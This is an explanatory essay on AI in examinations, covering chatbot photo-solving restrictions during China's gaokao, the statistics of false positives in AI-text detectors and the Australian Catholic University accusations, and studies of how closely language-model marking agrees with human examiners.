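The gaokao, China's national university entrance exam, had 13.35 million applicants in 2025. During exam hours from 7 to 10 June, the companies behind the country's most popular chatbots restricted the feature that answers photographed questions. Ding (2025), in *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam*, lists Alibaba's Qwen, Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi among the chatbots affected. Yuanbao told users that the function was unavailable during gaokao hours "to ensure the fairness" of the exam.

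The companies blocked different kinds of requests. Alibaba's Tongyi app stopped solving photographed problems but could still recognise other pictures, and ByteDance's Doubao accepted landscape photos but refused exam questions, according to City News Service (2026). Kimi refused every image. Some platforms also blocked typed requests that mentioned the gaokao or particular exam subjects (zhangxinyue, 2025).

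University students who weren't taking the gaokao lost a tool they used for their own work. One complained on the social network Weibo that they couldn't upload pictures to DeepSeek and had to download ChatGPT again, according to Mothership's *China shuts down AI tools during national 'gaokao' exams to prevent cheating* (2025).

The companies repeated the restrictions in 2026. *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？* (伍 and 霍, 2026) describes a test by reporters outside a Shenzhen exam centre. At 8.30 on the first morning, before the exam had begun, they sent Doubao a picture of a mock paper from an iPhone and a Huawei phone, and it refused on both. The message on the iPhone was that the function was closed for the exam, but the one on the Huawei phone was only that the image was unacceptable and the upload had failed. Once the exam was under way, Yuanbao, Qwen and DeepSeek also refused the mock paper.

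Companies can't easily avoid refusing mock papers, because the real questions are secret until the exam starts and can't be loaded into a filter in advance. The filter has to block anything that resembles an exam question, including other people's homework. The controls in 2026 also covered online homework tools for schoolchildren, according to SBS's *중국 AI 기업들, 대입 시험 '가오카오' 기간 문제풀이 기능 통제* (2026).

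Critics doubted that the shutdown was necessary, since gaokao halls already have signal jamming, metal detectors and AI surveillance. 世界新聞網's *豆包、騰訊元寶…中國高考期間 多家AI平台證實禁識圖答題* (2026) noted shortly before the 2026 exam that no case of AI cheating in the gaokao had become public. This could mean that the measures work or that they were never needed. Supporters answer that people can hide smart devices and that a chatbot replies in seconds. The Korean case shows that a hidden camera can escape human supervision. The shutdown inconveniences people who aren't taking the exam for a few hours on four days of the year, which is worthwhile if it prevents even a modest amount of cheating. But it works only if every major company joins in, and it cannot stop a candidate who uses a foreign service or a model running on a private computer.

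### How an AI-text detector works

A shutdown is meant to prevent cheating, whereas a detector looks for signs of it in the finished work. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* advises using the tool on passages of at least 300 words, because accuracy increases with length. A detector would therefore have been useless on the multiple-choice papers in Mexico and South Korea, where a copied answer looks the same as an honest one. Universities mainly use detectors on essays and take-home work.

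Some detectors measure how predictable the wording is. A language model calculates how probable each word was, given the words before it. Since a model writes by choosing probable words, its prose tends to score as predictable. The usual measure is perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. Suppose four words had probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 0.0156, the fourth root of that is 0.354, and the perplexity is 1 ÷ 0.354 = 2.8. A passage with two less expected words might have probabilities of 0.5, 0.02, 0.25 and 0.01, for a perplexity of 14.1. The first passage looks more like a model's work, but a person writing a standard phrase would get the same figure.

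Other detectors are classifiers, which developers train to tell human and machine text apart using large collections of both. They resemble trained scoring engines but predict a text's origin instead of its mark. A classifier can pick up patterns that perplexity misses, but it may perform poorly on kinds of writing that were rare in its training data.

Both types of detector examine only the text, not how the candidate produced it. The score is also easy to misread. A Turnitin score of 84 per cent means that the software attributes 84 per cent of the text to AI, not that there is an 84 per cent chance that the candidate cheated.

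Someone has to choose the detector score above which a candidate is accused. This threshold is usually set by running the detector on texts known to be written by people and finding the score that only, say, one in 100 of them exceeds. Raising the threshold protects more innocent candidates but also lets more cheats through. The table shows hypothetical results for 1,000 scripts, of which 100 are AI-written.

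| Threshold | AI-written scripts flagged | Human scripts flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 32% |
| Middle | 90 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 9% |
| High | 70 of 100 | 1 of 900 | 1% |

The best row depends on the consequences of a flag. A teacher who only wants to decide which students to talk to might accept the middle row, but a university that expelled students because of a flag would need something stricter than any of the rows.

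### How many of the flagged candidates are innocent

A false-positive rate of 1 per cent sounds as if 1 per cent of accusations would be wrong. But the rate is a share of innocent candidates, and the share of accusations that are wrong also depends on how many candidates cheated. If d is the share of AI-written scripts that the detector catches, f is its false-positive rate and p is the share of scripts that are AI-written, then

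share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − p) ÷ [dp + f(1 − p)]

With 1,000 scripts, 90 per cent detection and a 1 per cent false-positive rate:

- If 10 per cent are AI-written, the detector flags 90 guilty candidates and 9 innocent ones, so 9 per cent of the flags are wrong.
- If 5 per cent are AI-written, it flags 45 guilty candidates and 9 or 10 innocent ones, so 17 per cent are wrong.
- If 1 per cent are AI-written, it flags 9 guilty candidates and about 10 innocent ones, so just over half are wrong.

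The detector is identical in all three cases. It produces the least trustworthy accusations in the most honest classes.

Candidates who cheat can also run their text through a tool that makes it look human-written. If this cut detection from 90 to 30 per cent in the second case, the detector would flag 15 guilty candidates and, as before, 9 or 10 innocent ones. Nearly four in ten flags would then be wrong, and the guilty candidates it missed would be those who had made the most effort to cheat.

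The University of Melbourne gives a false-positive rate of 0.7 per cent for Turnitin's detector on whole documents. The figure comes from a test on 800,000 papers submitted before 2019, presumably all written by humans, of which the detector wrongly flagged about 5,600. A student who submits 30 pieces of work over a degree, each with an independent 0.7 per cent risk, has a 19 per cent chance of at least one false flag. The risks are unlikely to be independent, because people tend to keep their writing style. Fewer students would then get a false flag, but some of them would get several, and a disciplinary panel might take the repetition as proof of cheating.

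The test papers were also written before 2019. Many students now accept suggestions from grammar software or translate phrases from another language, and a rate measured on the older papers does not cover their work.

### Writers working in a second language

An average rate can hide a large difference between groups. If a tenth of students write in a second language, and the detector wrongly flags 3.4 per cent of their work and 0.4 per cent of everyone else's, the overall rate is 0.1 × 3.4 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.7 per cent. That matches the figure Melbourne gives, yet the second-language students' work is more than eight times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

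In a 2023 Stanford study by Liang and colleagues, seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, more than half of a set of essays written for TOEFL, the English test, as AI-written. They made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. The likely reason is that people writing in a second language use a smaller vocabulary and more common phrases, which lowers perplexity. The study tested detectors from early 2023 and did not include Turnitin's, so its results can't be taken as the error rate of a current product.

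More recent evidence supports the same conclusion but is less precise. In July 2025, the ombudsman for higher education in England and Wales published four cases of alleged AI misconduct. In one, a student told the university's panel that they had used Google to find synonyms because English was not their first language, and the panel recorded this as an admission of using AI to paraphrase. The ombudsman partly upheld the student's complaint, finding among other things that the university had never considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers (Aformeziem, 2026, *Catching the wrong students*).

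In November 2026, a study by England's university regulator, the Office for Students, and the charity Advance HE called current detectors unreliable for determining whether a student had used AI, according to EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable*. The study drew on discussions with more than 300 students and staff at over 120 institutions. Neither the ombudsman's case nor these discussions measured a false-positive rate, so they don't show how much that rate differs between native and non-native writers today. A good test would run current detectors on typed answers from supervised exams, where the examiners know that a person wrote every word, and report the false-positive rate for each group.

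### The Australian Catholic University

The best-documented large case is at the Australian Catholic University, which recorded nearly 6,000 referrals for alleged academic misconduct in 2024. About 90 per cent of them concerned AI, according to internal documents obtained by Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) describes a nursing student, Madeleine, who had to explain in writing why the accusation might have arisen. The university took six months to clear her. During that time her transcript read "results withheld", which she believes was part of the reason she missed out on a graduate job.

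At Australian Catholic University (ACU), Turnitin attributed 84 per cent of a paramedic student's essay to AI. He had supplied dozens of pages in his defence, but when he asked for further evidence, the university sent him a copy of the essay without Turnitin's highlighting. Integrity officers also asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories, a practice that ACU says it has ended.

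The university disputes much of this. Its deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, called the figures "substantially overstated". She said ACU had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals and immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence. But the emails and documents obtained by the ABC indicate that the university regularly relied on the detector's report alone.

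The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. If only 10 per cent of the 6,000 referrals concerned anything other than AI, there could be at most about 600 confirmed breaches of other kinds. Broadley said that about half of the confirmed breaches involved AI, so the total could be at most about 1,200. That would leave at least 4,800 or so referrals without a confirmed breach, far more than the quarter that ACU says it dismissed. Either the internal figures are too high, as Broadley says, or many cases ended in some other way.

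Even the number of dismissed cases does not show how many accusations were false. A university may drop a case against a guilty student for lack of proof, and some innocent students may have accepted a penalty to end the matter. ACU would not say how many students it had wrongly accused.

ACU found the detector ineffective and stopped using it in March 2025. Internal documents show that the university had known of problems for more than a year. Turnitin itself warns that its reports may misidentify text and should not be the sole basis for action against a student.

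Other universities have also doubted AI detectors. At the University of Melbourne, a panel asked a student one question at a five-minute hearing, then told the student how unreliable the technology was. The university dropped the allegation the following week, according to the student union, UMSU. AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) reports that American universities were also shunning detectors by October 2026.

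### The case for keeping a detector

Abandoning the software does not end false accusations. ACU students were still complaining about them online in September 2025, six months after the university stopped using the detector. Teachers also form their own suspicions. One community college instructor told The New York Times, in an article republished by The Indian Express, that experienced teachers can usually recognise low-effort AI text within 30 seconds. She may be right, but nobody has tested her judgement on a sample as large as 800,000 papers. A university can at least measure a detector's error rate, and a teacher's dislike of a student does not affect the detector's result.

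A detector's result is best treated as evidence that changes the odds that a script is AI-written. If a detector flags 90 per cent of AI-written scripts and 1 per cent of human-written ones, an AI-written script is 90 times as likely to be flagged as a human-written one. If 5 per cent of scripts are AI-written, the odds that a particular script is AI-written are 1 to 19 before a flag and 90 to 19 after it, which is a probability of 83 per cent. That justifies further investigation but is a poor reason to fail someone.

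Further evidence can raise or lower the odds. Suppose the essay cites nonexistent sources, and that this is 20 times as common in AI-written work. The odds rise to 1,800 to 19, or 99 per cent. If the student instead produces a convincing history of drafts, and such histories are ten times as common among honest writers, the odds fall to 90 to 190, or 32 per cent. These ratios are invented, and a real panel could only guess at them.

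The multiplication works only if the pieces of evidence are independent. A second detector, or a teacher who finds the essay suspiciously smooth, adds less than it seems to, because both are likely to make the same mistake about plain prose as the first detector. Drafts, sources and a conversation about the essay's argument are more useful because they provide evidence that doesn't depend on the wording. Garcia Mathewson's *AI detection tools falsely accuse international students of cheating* describes how Taylor Hahn, who teaches at Johns Hopkins University, sought such evidence in 2023 when Turnitin attributed more than 90 per cent of a student's paper to AI. He arranged a video call, explained the finding and asked to see the student's notes.

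## How a language model arrives at a mark, and how far it agrees with examiners

Once an exam body has accepted an answer as the candidate's own work, it has to mark it. Following one answer through generative marking by a language model helps show where errors can enter and why they can go unnoticed even when the model's marks agree well with examiners' marks.

### One answer, from instructions to mark

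Suppose a science paper has a two-mark question, "Why does a puddle dry faster on a windy day?" The mark scheme gives one mark for saying that wind carries away the damp air above the puddle and one for saying that more water can then evaporate. A candidate writes, "The wind blows the wet air off so the water goes quicker."

The marking software first joins the instructions, the question, the mark scheme, the candidate's answer and the required reply format into one long text. The instructions can be short. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) told their language models to compare the answer with a model solution, award a whole number of marks, invent no criteria of their own and credit correct alternative methods.

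The language model then predicts what comes next. At the point where the mark belongs, its probabilities might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Next piece of text | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.42 |
| Anything else | 0.01 |

The candidate gets one mark if the software takes the most probable piece of text, but the same answer will sometimes get two if the software draws at random according to the probabilities.

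Williamson explains that a probability such as 0.55 describes how likely a piece of text is to come next, and need not match how often the resulting statement is true. The figure therefore does not mean that the mark has a 55 per cent chance of being right. To find out how reliable such marks are, an exam board would have to collect many answers on which the model produced 0.55 and count how often examiners chose the same mark.

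The two likely marks have similar probabilities here because it is unclear whether "goes quicker" counts as a reference to evaporation. Examiners would settle this at standardisation and then apply the decision to every script. The model doesn't have that decision unless someone adds it to the mark scheme, so a slightly different phrase in the next script could make the other mark more likely.

The software may also prompt the model to justify the mark. By then the "1" is part of the text the model is continuing, so it will probably write a justification that fits it, such as that the candidate explains how wind removes damp air but does not mention evaporation. If the mark had been 2, the model could just as easily have written that "goes quicker" shows an understanding of evaporation. Some developers ask for the reasons first, so that the reasons can influence the mark. Karjus, Allkivi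 and colleagues did this with Estonian essays in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026). They sent each essay to the model nine times, once for each criterion, to stop the criteria from affecting one another.

Asking a model about each criterion separately does not guarantee that it judges them separately. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, looked at the numbers inside 25 small language models at the point where each would write its score for an English test. They had another model spoil good answers in one respect, such as grammar or vocabulary, and used the difference between the internal numbers for the good and spoiled versions as a "direction" for that criterion. They then pushed the models' internal numbers along one of these directions during scoring. When an answer had bad grammar, pushing along the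 grammar direction changed the score by almost the same amount as pushing along the vocabulary direction. The advantage of the matching direction was about 2 per cent of the effect.

A report that gives a candidate 3 for grammar and 4 for vocabulary may therefore be less informative than it looks. The experiment used only 75 answers and models without the further training that commercial systems receive, so its results may not apply to those systems. Human examiners also tend to let a good overall impression raise their marks on every criterion.

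### What an expert can inspect

A trained scoring engine could mark the puddle answer without generating any text. In a simple invented version, it starts every answer at 0.2 marks, adds 0.8 if the answer mentions moving air and adds 1.0 if it mentions evaporation. The developers obtained these numbers by fitting a formula to several hundred marked answers. The candidate gets 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0 marks, and an expert can see that the answer missed the other 1.0 because the engine found no mention of evaporation. An expert who disagrees with that finding can identify the rule that needs changing.

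Williamson compares how far experts can inspect different systems. The table covers three designs of trained scoring engine and generative marking.

| | Engine using chosen features | Neural network trained on marked answers | Language model adapted with marked answers | Generative marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can an expert follow the whole calculation? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Does the mark depend on relevant features? | The designers control this | Needs investigation | Needs investigation | Needs investigation |
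| Can the builders list all the training data? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Could it learn bias from human marking? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Could it carry bias from other training text? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

One advantage of generative marking is that nobody has trained the model to copy a particular group of examiners. But its marks are also shaped by whatever it learned from a vast body of text that the exam board cannot inspect.

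For the Estonian study, Karjus and colleagues also built an engine of the most open kind. It used 108 measurements, such as sentence length and the number of corrections a spelling and grammar tool would make. For punctuation, the measurement most closely related to the examiners' marks was how often the tool would insert a missing punctuation mark. The engine did at least as well as the language models on the five language criteria, and clearly better on punctuation and spelling. Part of its advantage came from giving fractions of a mark, which the language models could not do. The researchers did not use it for the other four criteria, which cover matters such as argument and use of sources.

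### Measuring agreement

Exact agreement is the share of answers to which two markers give the same mark. It is easy to understand, but a system can score well on it without doing any real marking. If examiners give 60 per cent of essays an upper second, a program that gives every essay an upper second without reading it agrees exactly with them on 60 per cent of essays.

Quadratic weighted kappa corrects for this kind of luck and penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones. It compares the actual differences between two markers with the differences that would arise if someone shuffled one marker's marks and assigned them to answers at random:

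quadratic weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference for the same answer) ÷ (average squared difference for random pairs)

If xᵢ is the examiner's mark for answer i, yᵢ is the system's mark and there are n answers, then

κ = 1 − [Σᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ)² ÷ n] ÷ [ΣᵢΣⱼ(xᵢ − yⱼ)² ÷ n²]

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A program that gives everyone an upper second has a kappa of 0. In the following invented example, an examiner and two systems mark ten answers, each out of five.

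| Answer | Examiner | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

System A matches the examiner's mark on six answers (60 per cent) and System B on nine (90 per cent). System A is one mark too high on the other four, so its squared differences add up to 4. System B is two marks off on one answer, so its squared differences also add up to 4. The average squared difference is therefore 0.4 for both. Pairing each of the examiner's marks with each of a system's marks gives 100 pairs, and their average squared difference is 4 for either system.

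Both systems: κ = 1 − 0.4 ÷ 4 = 0.90

A kappa of 0.90 would impress most exam boards, but the two systems would harm candidates in different ways. If the pass mark is 3, System A passes one candidate who should have failed, and System B fails one who should have passed comfortably. System A's overmarking would show up in the average mark, but System B's error is harder to find without reading the script.

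Kappa also depends on how much the candidates differ. When they all deserve similar marks, marks paired at random are already close together, so the same marking errors give a lower kappa.

Researchers often also report a rank correlation, which measures how closely two markers agree on the order of the answers. It is 1 for the same order, about 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for the reverse. Yeadon and colleagues give the example of five essays that deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. A marker who gives these marks in reverse order gets the average and spread right but gives the best essay the lowest mark.

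### Physics questions with a definite answer

Language models have done best on short questions with a definite answer. Yeadon and colleagues at Durham University had five models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1) mark answers to 771 questions from the university's physics exams. They had no model solutions to mark against. Their marks differed from the question setters' by an average of 20 to 25 per cent of the marks available, or a little over one mark on a five-mark question. The rank correlations were between 0.61 and 0.69.

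The answers came from the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because the researchers could not get students' scripts. Students make different mistakes and write by hand, so these results are probably better than a real exam would produce.

The Durham team used another 1,151 questions, from GCSE and A-level papers and university textbooks, to test whether language models mark more accurately when given a model solution. Three human markers set the standard by majority vote. The average of the five language models' marks differed from that standard by 12.7 per cent of the available marks without a solution and by 8.3 per cent with one.

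Giving the models a solution mainly helped them catch wrong answers that looked right. One question asked for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. The answer had neat working and the right units but left out atmospheric pressure, so its result was almost seven times too small. All five models gave it the mark when they had no solution. It was one of 13 answers that every model gave full marks and the human markers had given zero. Solutions cut that number to two.

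But the opposite error became slightly more common. Without a solution, all five models gave a mark of zero to the same nine answers that had earned full marks from the human markers. With a solution, the number rose to 12. In one case, the question asked how much longer a 100-metre football pitch is than a 100-yard one. The expected answer was 9.4 yards, and the models rejected 9.361 yards, which is the same figure with less rounding. A human marker knows that the question is about converting units and that the extra decimals do not matter.

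The researchers then gave the models false solutions, for example with the sign reversed or the number ten times too large. The average error rose to 31.6 per cent, compared with 12.7 per cent when the models had no solution. On the 652 answers that human markers had given full marks, the models deducted between 29 and 60 per cent of the marks on average. Five fully correct answers to longer questions got zero from every model.

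The instructions had told the models to mark strictly against the solution, which partly explains why they followed a wrong one. But these models could mark most of the questions reasonably well with no solution, and a wrong one still made their marking worse. Generative marking would therefore not catch a wrong answer key, like those that exam bodies sometimes discover after an exam. An examiner would probably suspect the key after several good candidates gave the same "wrong" answer. A check on the rank order might also miss the problem, since the models' rank correlations with the human markers stayed between 0.59 and 0.74.

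### Essays

Agreement is lower on essays and varies more from place to place. OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment* gives the full figures from the Cambridge-led study of psychology essays. The 761 essays came from 125 volunteers, covered 87 assignments and had official marks. The researchers tried 27 versions of the instructions on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The versions differed in how much of the mark scheme they included, whether they described the usual spread of marks, and how they told the model to arrive at a mark. The table shows a weighted average of the three models' marks, with each model using its best version of the instructions.

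| | Cambridge | Nottingham | Manchester Metropolitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 133 | 172 | 456 |
| Same degree band as the lecturers | 63% | 53% | 35% |
| Average difference in marks (out of 100) | 5.2 | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

Across all 761 essays, the models and the lecturers chose the same band about 44 per cent of the time. This slightly overstates their agreement, because the researchers used a fifth of the essays to choose the best instructions and then included those essays in the results. One measure of agreement is also not enough. The average difference was 5.2 marks at both Cambridge and Nottingham, but kappa was much lower at Nottingham.

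A language model's marks can agree well with examiners' marks on average while individual marks are far off. *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT's marks for 50 first-year bioscience essays with those of the original markers. It tested ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant under four conditions. In one, ChatGPT got only the mark scheme and the essay. In another, it marked the essays one after another in a single chat. In the other two, it also saw examples of human marks, once with the marker's feedback and once without.

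Human markers gave an average of 66.1. ChatGPT's average ranged from 3.6 marks below that to 7.3 above it, depending on the version and condition. The differences on individual essays were much larger, ranging from 24 marks below the human mark to 21 above it. Both versions gave the highest marks when they marked all the essays in a single chat, and the researchers could not explain why. Giving ChatGPT examples of human marks improved its marking only modestly.

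In the Estonian study, five older GPT and Gemini models marked essays from a spring 2024 trial run of the national school-leaving exams. Two examiners had marked each of the essays, 781 from the end of basic school (grade 9) and 764 from the end of upper secondary school (grade 12). On a scale of 0 to 27, the models differed from the examiners' average by 2.7 to 4.2 marks in grade 9. In grade 12, where the researchers tested only two of the models, the difference was 3.4 to 5.0 marks.

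Karjus and colleagues found this encouraging and argue that machine-assisted marking is workable if people keep control of the final mark. They note that the models' totals usually fell within the range of human marks. That was true of four of the five models in grade 9 but only one of the two in grade 12. The range was also generous, because it ran from the sum of the lower marks on each criterion to the sum of the higher ones. If two examiners both gave a total of 16 but differed by one mark on eight criteria, four in each direction, the range would be 12 to 20. A model could be four marks away from both examiners and still count as within the range.

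The study also shows that a correction for how strictly a model marks may not carry over from one exam to another. GPT-4.1 was 1.7 marks too generous in grade 9 and 4.7 marks too generous in grade 12. The mark schemes were similar, but examiners expected more of the older pupils, and the model apparently did not raise its standard to match. Telling it to be less lenient reduced the grade 12 excess only to 4.3 marks. Gemini 2.0 Flash was 1.1 marks too strict in grade 9 but 1.7 marks too generous in grade 12, so raising its grade 12 marks to offset the strictness found in grade 9 would have made them less accurate.

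### Why short questions are easier to mark

The Durham study offers the most direct comparison, because the same models marked short questions, essays and graphs from one subject. Each of the 55 essay scripts contained five short pieces on topics such as interpretations of quantum mechanics. The average of the models' marks for these scripts had a rank correlation of 0.09 with the average of five human markers. Adding a mark scheme did not help. For the 1,400 graphs, which students or older AI models had produced with code, the correlation was between 0.84 and 0.91.

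A marker can check a graph's labels, units and scale, or the result of a calculation, against a list of acceptable answers. Williamson points out that with such a list, the experts have already made the hard judgements and the marker mainly has to look for a match. An essay scheme instead describes levels of performance, and the marker must decide which description fits best and then choose a mark within that level. Kay and colleagues suspect that words such as "good", "excellent" and "outstanding" are part of the problem. Examiners learn what their department means by "excellent" from marking hundreds of scripts, and a general-purpose model lacks that experience.

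The length of an answer also affects how accurately a model marks it. On the Durham exam questions, the models' errors tended to be larger on questions worth more marks, although the number of marks explained only about a fifth of the variation. A long calculation gives the marker several steps to judge, and a mistake at one step affects how much credit the later ones deserve.

The Durham essays also show how a system can seem to improve without marking any better. When the researchers gave the models example scripts with their marks, the average error fell from 13.4 marks to 3.2, but the rank correlation was 0.03. The models' marks were now in about the right range but still didn't reflect which scripts deserved higher ones. Giving every script 66 without reading it would probably have produced a similar average error, because the five markers barely agreed and their average therefore hardly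 changed from one script to the next.

### Strong work marked down and weak work marked up

The most common pattern in these essay studies is that models avoid very high and very low marks. In the OPRAISE study, the spread of each model's marks was between 47 and 82 per cent of the lecturers'. In the bioscience study, ChatGPT marked essays that the human marker had given 50 about 16 marks higher and those given 80 about 13 marks lower, which reduced the 30-mark gap between a weak essay and an excellent one to about one mark.

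Some of this would happen with a second human marker too. An essay with a very high mark is more likely than most to have had a generous marker, so a second marker will tend to give it less. If two examiners' marks have a correlation of 0.6, the same spread and an average of 66, an essay that one of them gave 80 will get about 66 + 0.6 × 14 = 74 from the other. That would account for about six of the 13 marks. Kay and colleagues had only one human mark per essay and chose essays to cover a wide range of marks, which makes this effect stronger. The narrow spread in the OPRAISE study is better evidence, because the researchers did not select essays by mark, and a second lecturer would normally spread marks about as widely as the first.

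The effect on grades can be large even if the average mark does not change. Suppose 1,000 candidates' marks follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. A system ranks them all correctly but moves every mark 40 per cent of the way towards 60, a shift within the range OPRAISE observed. The table uses the usual British degree bands.

| Band | Examiners | System |
|---|---|---|
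| First (70 and above) | 159 | 48 |
| Upper second (60–69) | 341 | 452 |
| Lower second (50–59) | 341 | 452 |
| Third (40–49) | 136 | 47 |
| Fail (below 40) | 23 | Fewer than 1 |

More than two-thirds of the firsts disappear, and almost nobody fails. Work must now be worth 77 to get a first, but work worth 27 passes. The average is unchanged and the rank correlation is 1, so the exam board would not notice the problem from either figure.

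Because the order is right in this example, the board could correct the marks by stretching them back. But real marks also contain random errors, which stretching enlarges. Undoing a 40 per cent squeeze turns a three-mark error into a five-mark error. In the bioscience study, ChatGPT's mark rose by only 0.038 for each additional mark from the human marker, so stretching would multiply every error by about 26.

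Better instructions have not solved the problem either. Some of OPRAISE's 27 versions of the instructions included the usual distribution of marks, and some also included a direction to counter the bias, but even the best versions still produced marks in too narrow a range. Example scripts may make this worse. When the Durham models were given examples from near the bottom to near the top of the range, the spread of their marks fell to 4.3, compared with 6.1 for the human markers.

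Without examples, the Durham models instead spread their marks widely. Their marks for the essays averaged 52, against 66 for the human markers, and had a spread of 11.0. The spread comes partly from combining five models of very different severity, but a board still cannot assume that a model will avoid extreme marks.

### Examiners disagree too

Comparing a model with an examiner assumes that the examiner is right, and examiners often disagree with one another. In Estonia's live upper secondary exam, two examiners mark each essay independently, and a third steps in if their marks differ by more than 30 per cent. This happened to 5.5 per cent of 7,220 essays in 2023 and 8.5 per cent of 7,672 in 2024. Candidates made only 69 appeals in 2023 and 96 in 2024, but more than half led to a higher mark.

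The Durham essays are an extreme case of disagreement between human markers. The five markers had experience of the course, yet any two of them differed by 6.8 marks on average, and their rank correlation was 0.05, so they hardly agreed on which scripts were better. The scripts may have been too similar in quality to rank. The models' failure to match the human order is therefore poor evidence that they cannot judge essays. Human markers agreed much better on the short physics questions, where all three gave the same mark 77 per cent of the time and two of the three agreed in almost all the rest.

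Disagreement between examiners limits how closely any system can agree with them. If the marks of two equally good examiners correlate at 0.6, a perfect marker's would correlate with either examiner's at only √0.6, or about 0.77. A kappa of 0.61 at Cambridge is therefore better than it looks, and OPRAISE describes it as close to what two human markers would achieve. The models at Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan fell short of that standard.

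The models also did worse than people on the short physics questions, where human markers disagree too little to explain much of the models' error. When given the correct solution, the models had a combined error of 8.3 per cent of the available marks, compared with 5.1 per cent for a typical human marker. The real difference is probably smaller, because each human marker had a vote in the majority decision used as the standard.

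Even where a model agrees with examiners as closely as they agree with one another, its errors may do more harm, because a single model repeats its systematic errors in every essay it marks, while a student's lecturers change over the course of a degree. Using several models would help only a little, because they evidently share tendencies that the lecturers do not. In the OPRAISE study, the kappa between any two models was above 0.74, higher than the kappa between the models' combined marks and the lecturers' marks at any of the three universities.

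Some exams rely on disagreement between examiners to find doubtful marks. In Estonia, a third examiner sees an essay only if the first two differ. If language models replaced the first two, the models would probably differ less often, so fewer essays would reach the third examiner even if more of the marks were wrong.

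## Why the same answer can get a different mark

A language model, like a human examiner, may give the same script a different mark the second time, though for different reasons. The model may have picked different words at random, or the provider's servers may have been busier. By the next exam series, the exam board may also have reworded the instructions, or the provider may have replaced the model.

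### Random choice of words

When software draws the mark for the puddle answer at random, one mark has a probability of 0.55 and two marks a probability of 0.42. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable text. If T is the temperature, the software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

adjusted pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) ÷ Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

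| Temperature | Chance of one mark | Chance of two marks | Chance that two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 42% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 37% | 47% |
| 0.2 | 79% | 21% | 33% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The formula doesn't work at a temperature of 0, so the software simply takes the most probable piece of text every time.

If the model writes its reasons before the mark, chance affects every word of those reasons. In one run the model may begin by writing that the candidate understands evaporation, and in another that the candidate never mentions it. The mark then tends to follow from that opening.

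*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) summarises an experiment in which Xue and colleagues had several models mark each answer five times. The chance-corrected agreement between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs was 0.985 at temperature 0 and 0.750 at temperature 1.

A temperature of 0 isn't always available for marking exams, and it may not give the most accurate marks. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, Frohn (2026) of Khan Academy notes that the GPT-5.4 models let users change the temperature only when reasoning is switched off, and that Google advises against changing it for Gemini 3 models. Frohn had models judge 900 conversations in which school pupils explained their mathematics. The smallest model, GPT-5.4 Nano, agreed with human markers more at temperature 1 (kappa 0.75) than at temperature 0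 (kappa 0.56). This is surprising, because one would normally expect random draws only to add noise. The larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash did about equally well at both settings.

### How much marks vary in practice

Researchers often report the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between answers rather than between runs. It can be high even when a model frequently gives the same answer different marks. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, Zhao and Li (2026) had GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen mark 996 short science answers three times each. The intraclass correlation for a single run was between 0.94 and 0.98, but two runs gave exactly the same mark 36 per cent of the time for GPT, 41 per cent for Qianwen and 72 per cent for DeepSeek.

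The two results are compatible because the answers ranged from correct to completely off-topic, and the marks changed little between runs compared with that range. GPT's marks typically changed by about 1.2 out of 20. A change of that size has little effect on the ranking of such a varied group, but it could decide whether a candidate near the pass mark passes.

Models also vary in how they mark the same handwritten work. In *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026), three models marked 291 criteria five times each, with their outputs sampled at random. The intraclass correlations were 0.79 to 0.87, but the models repeated their marks exactly on only 36 to 50 per cent of the criteria. AlGhamdi had Claude Opus 4.6 mark 15 handwritten computer graphics papers again after a week and found an intraclass correlation of 0.96.

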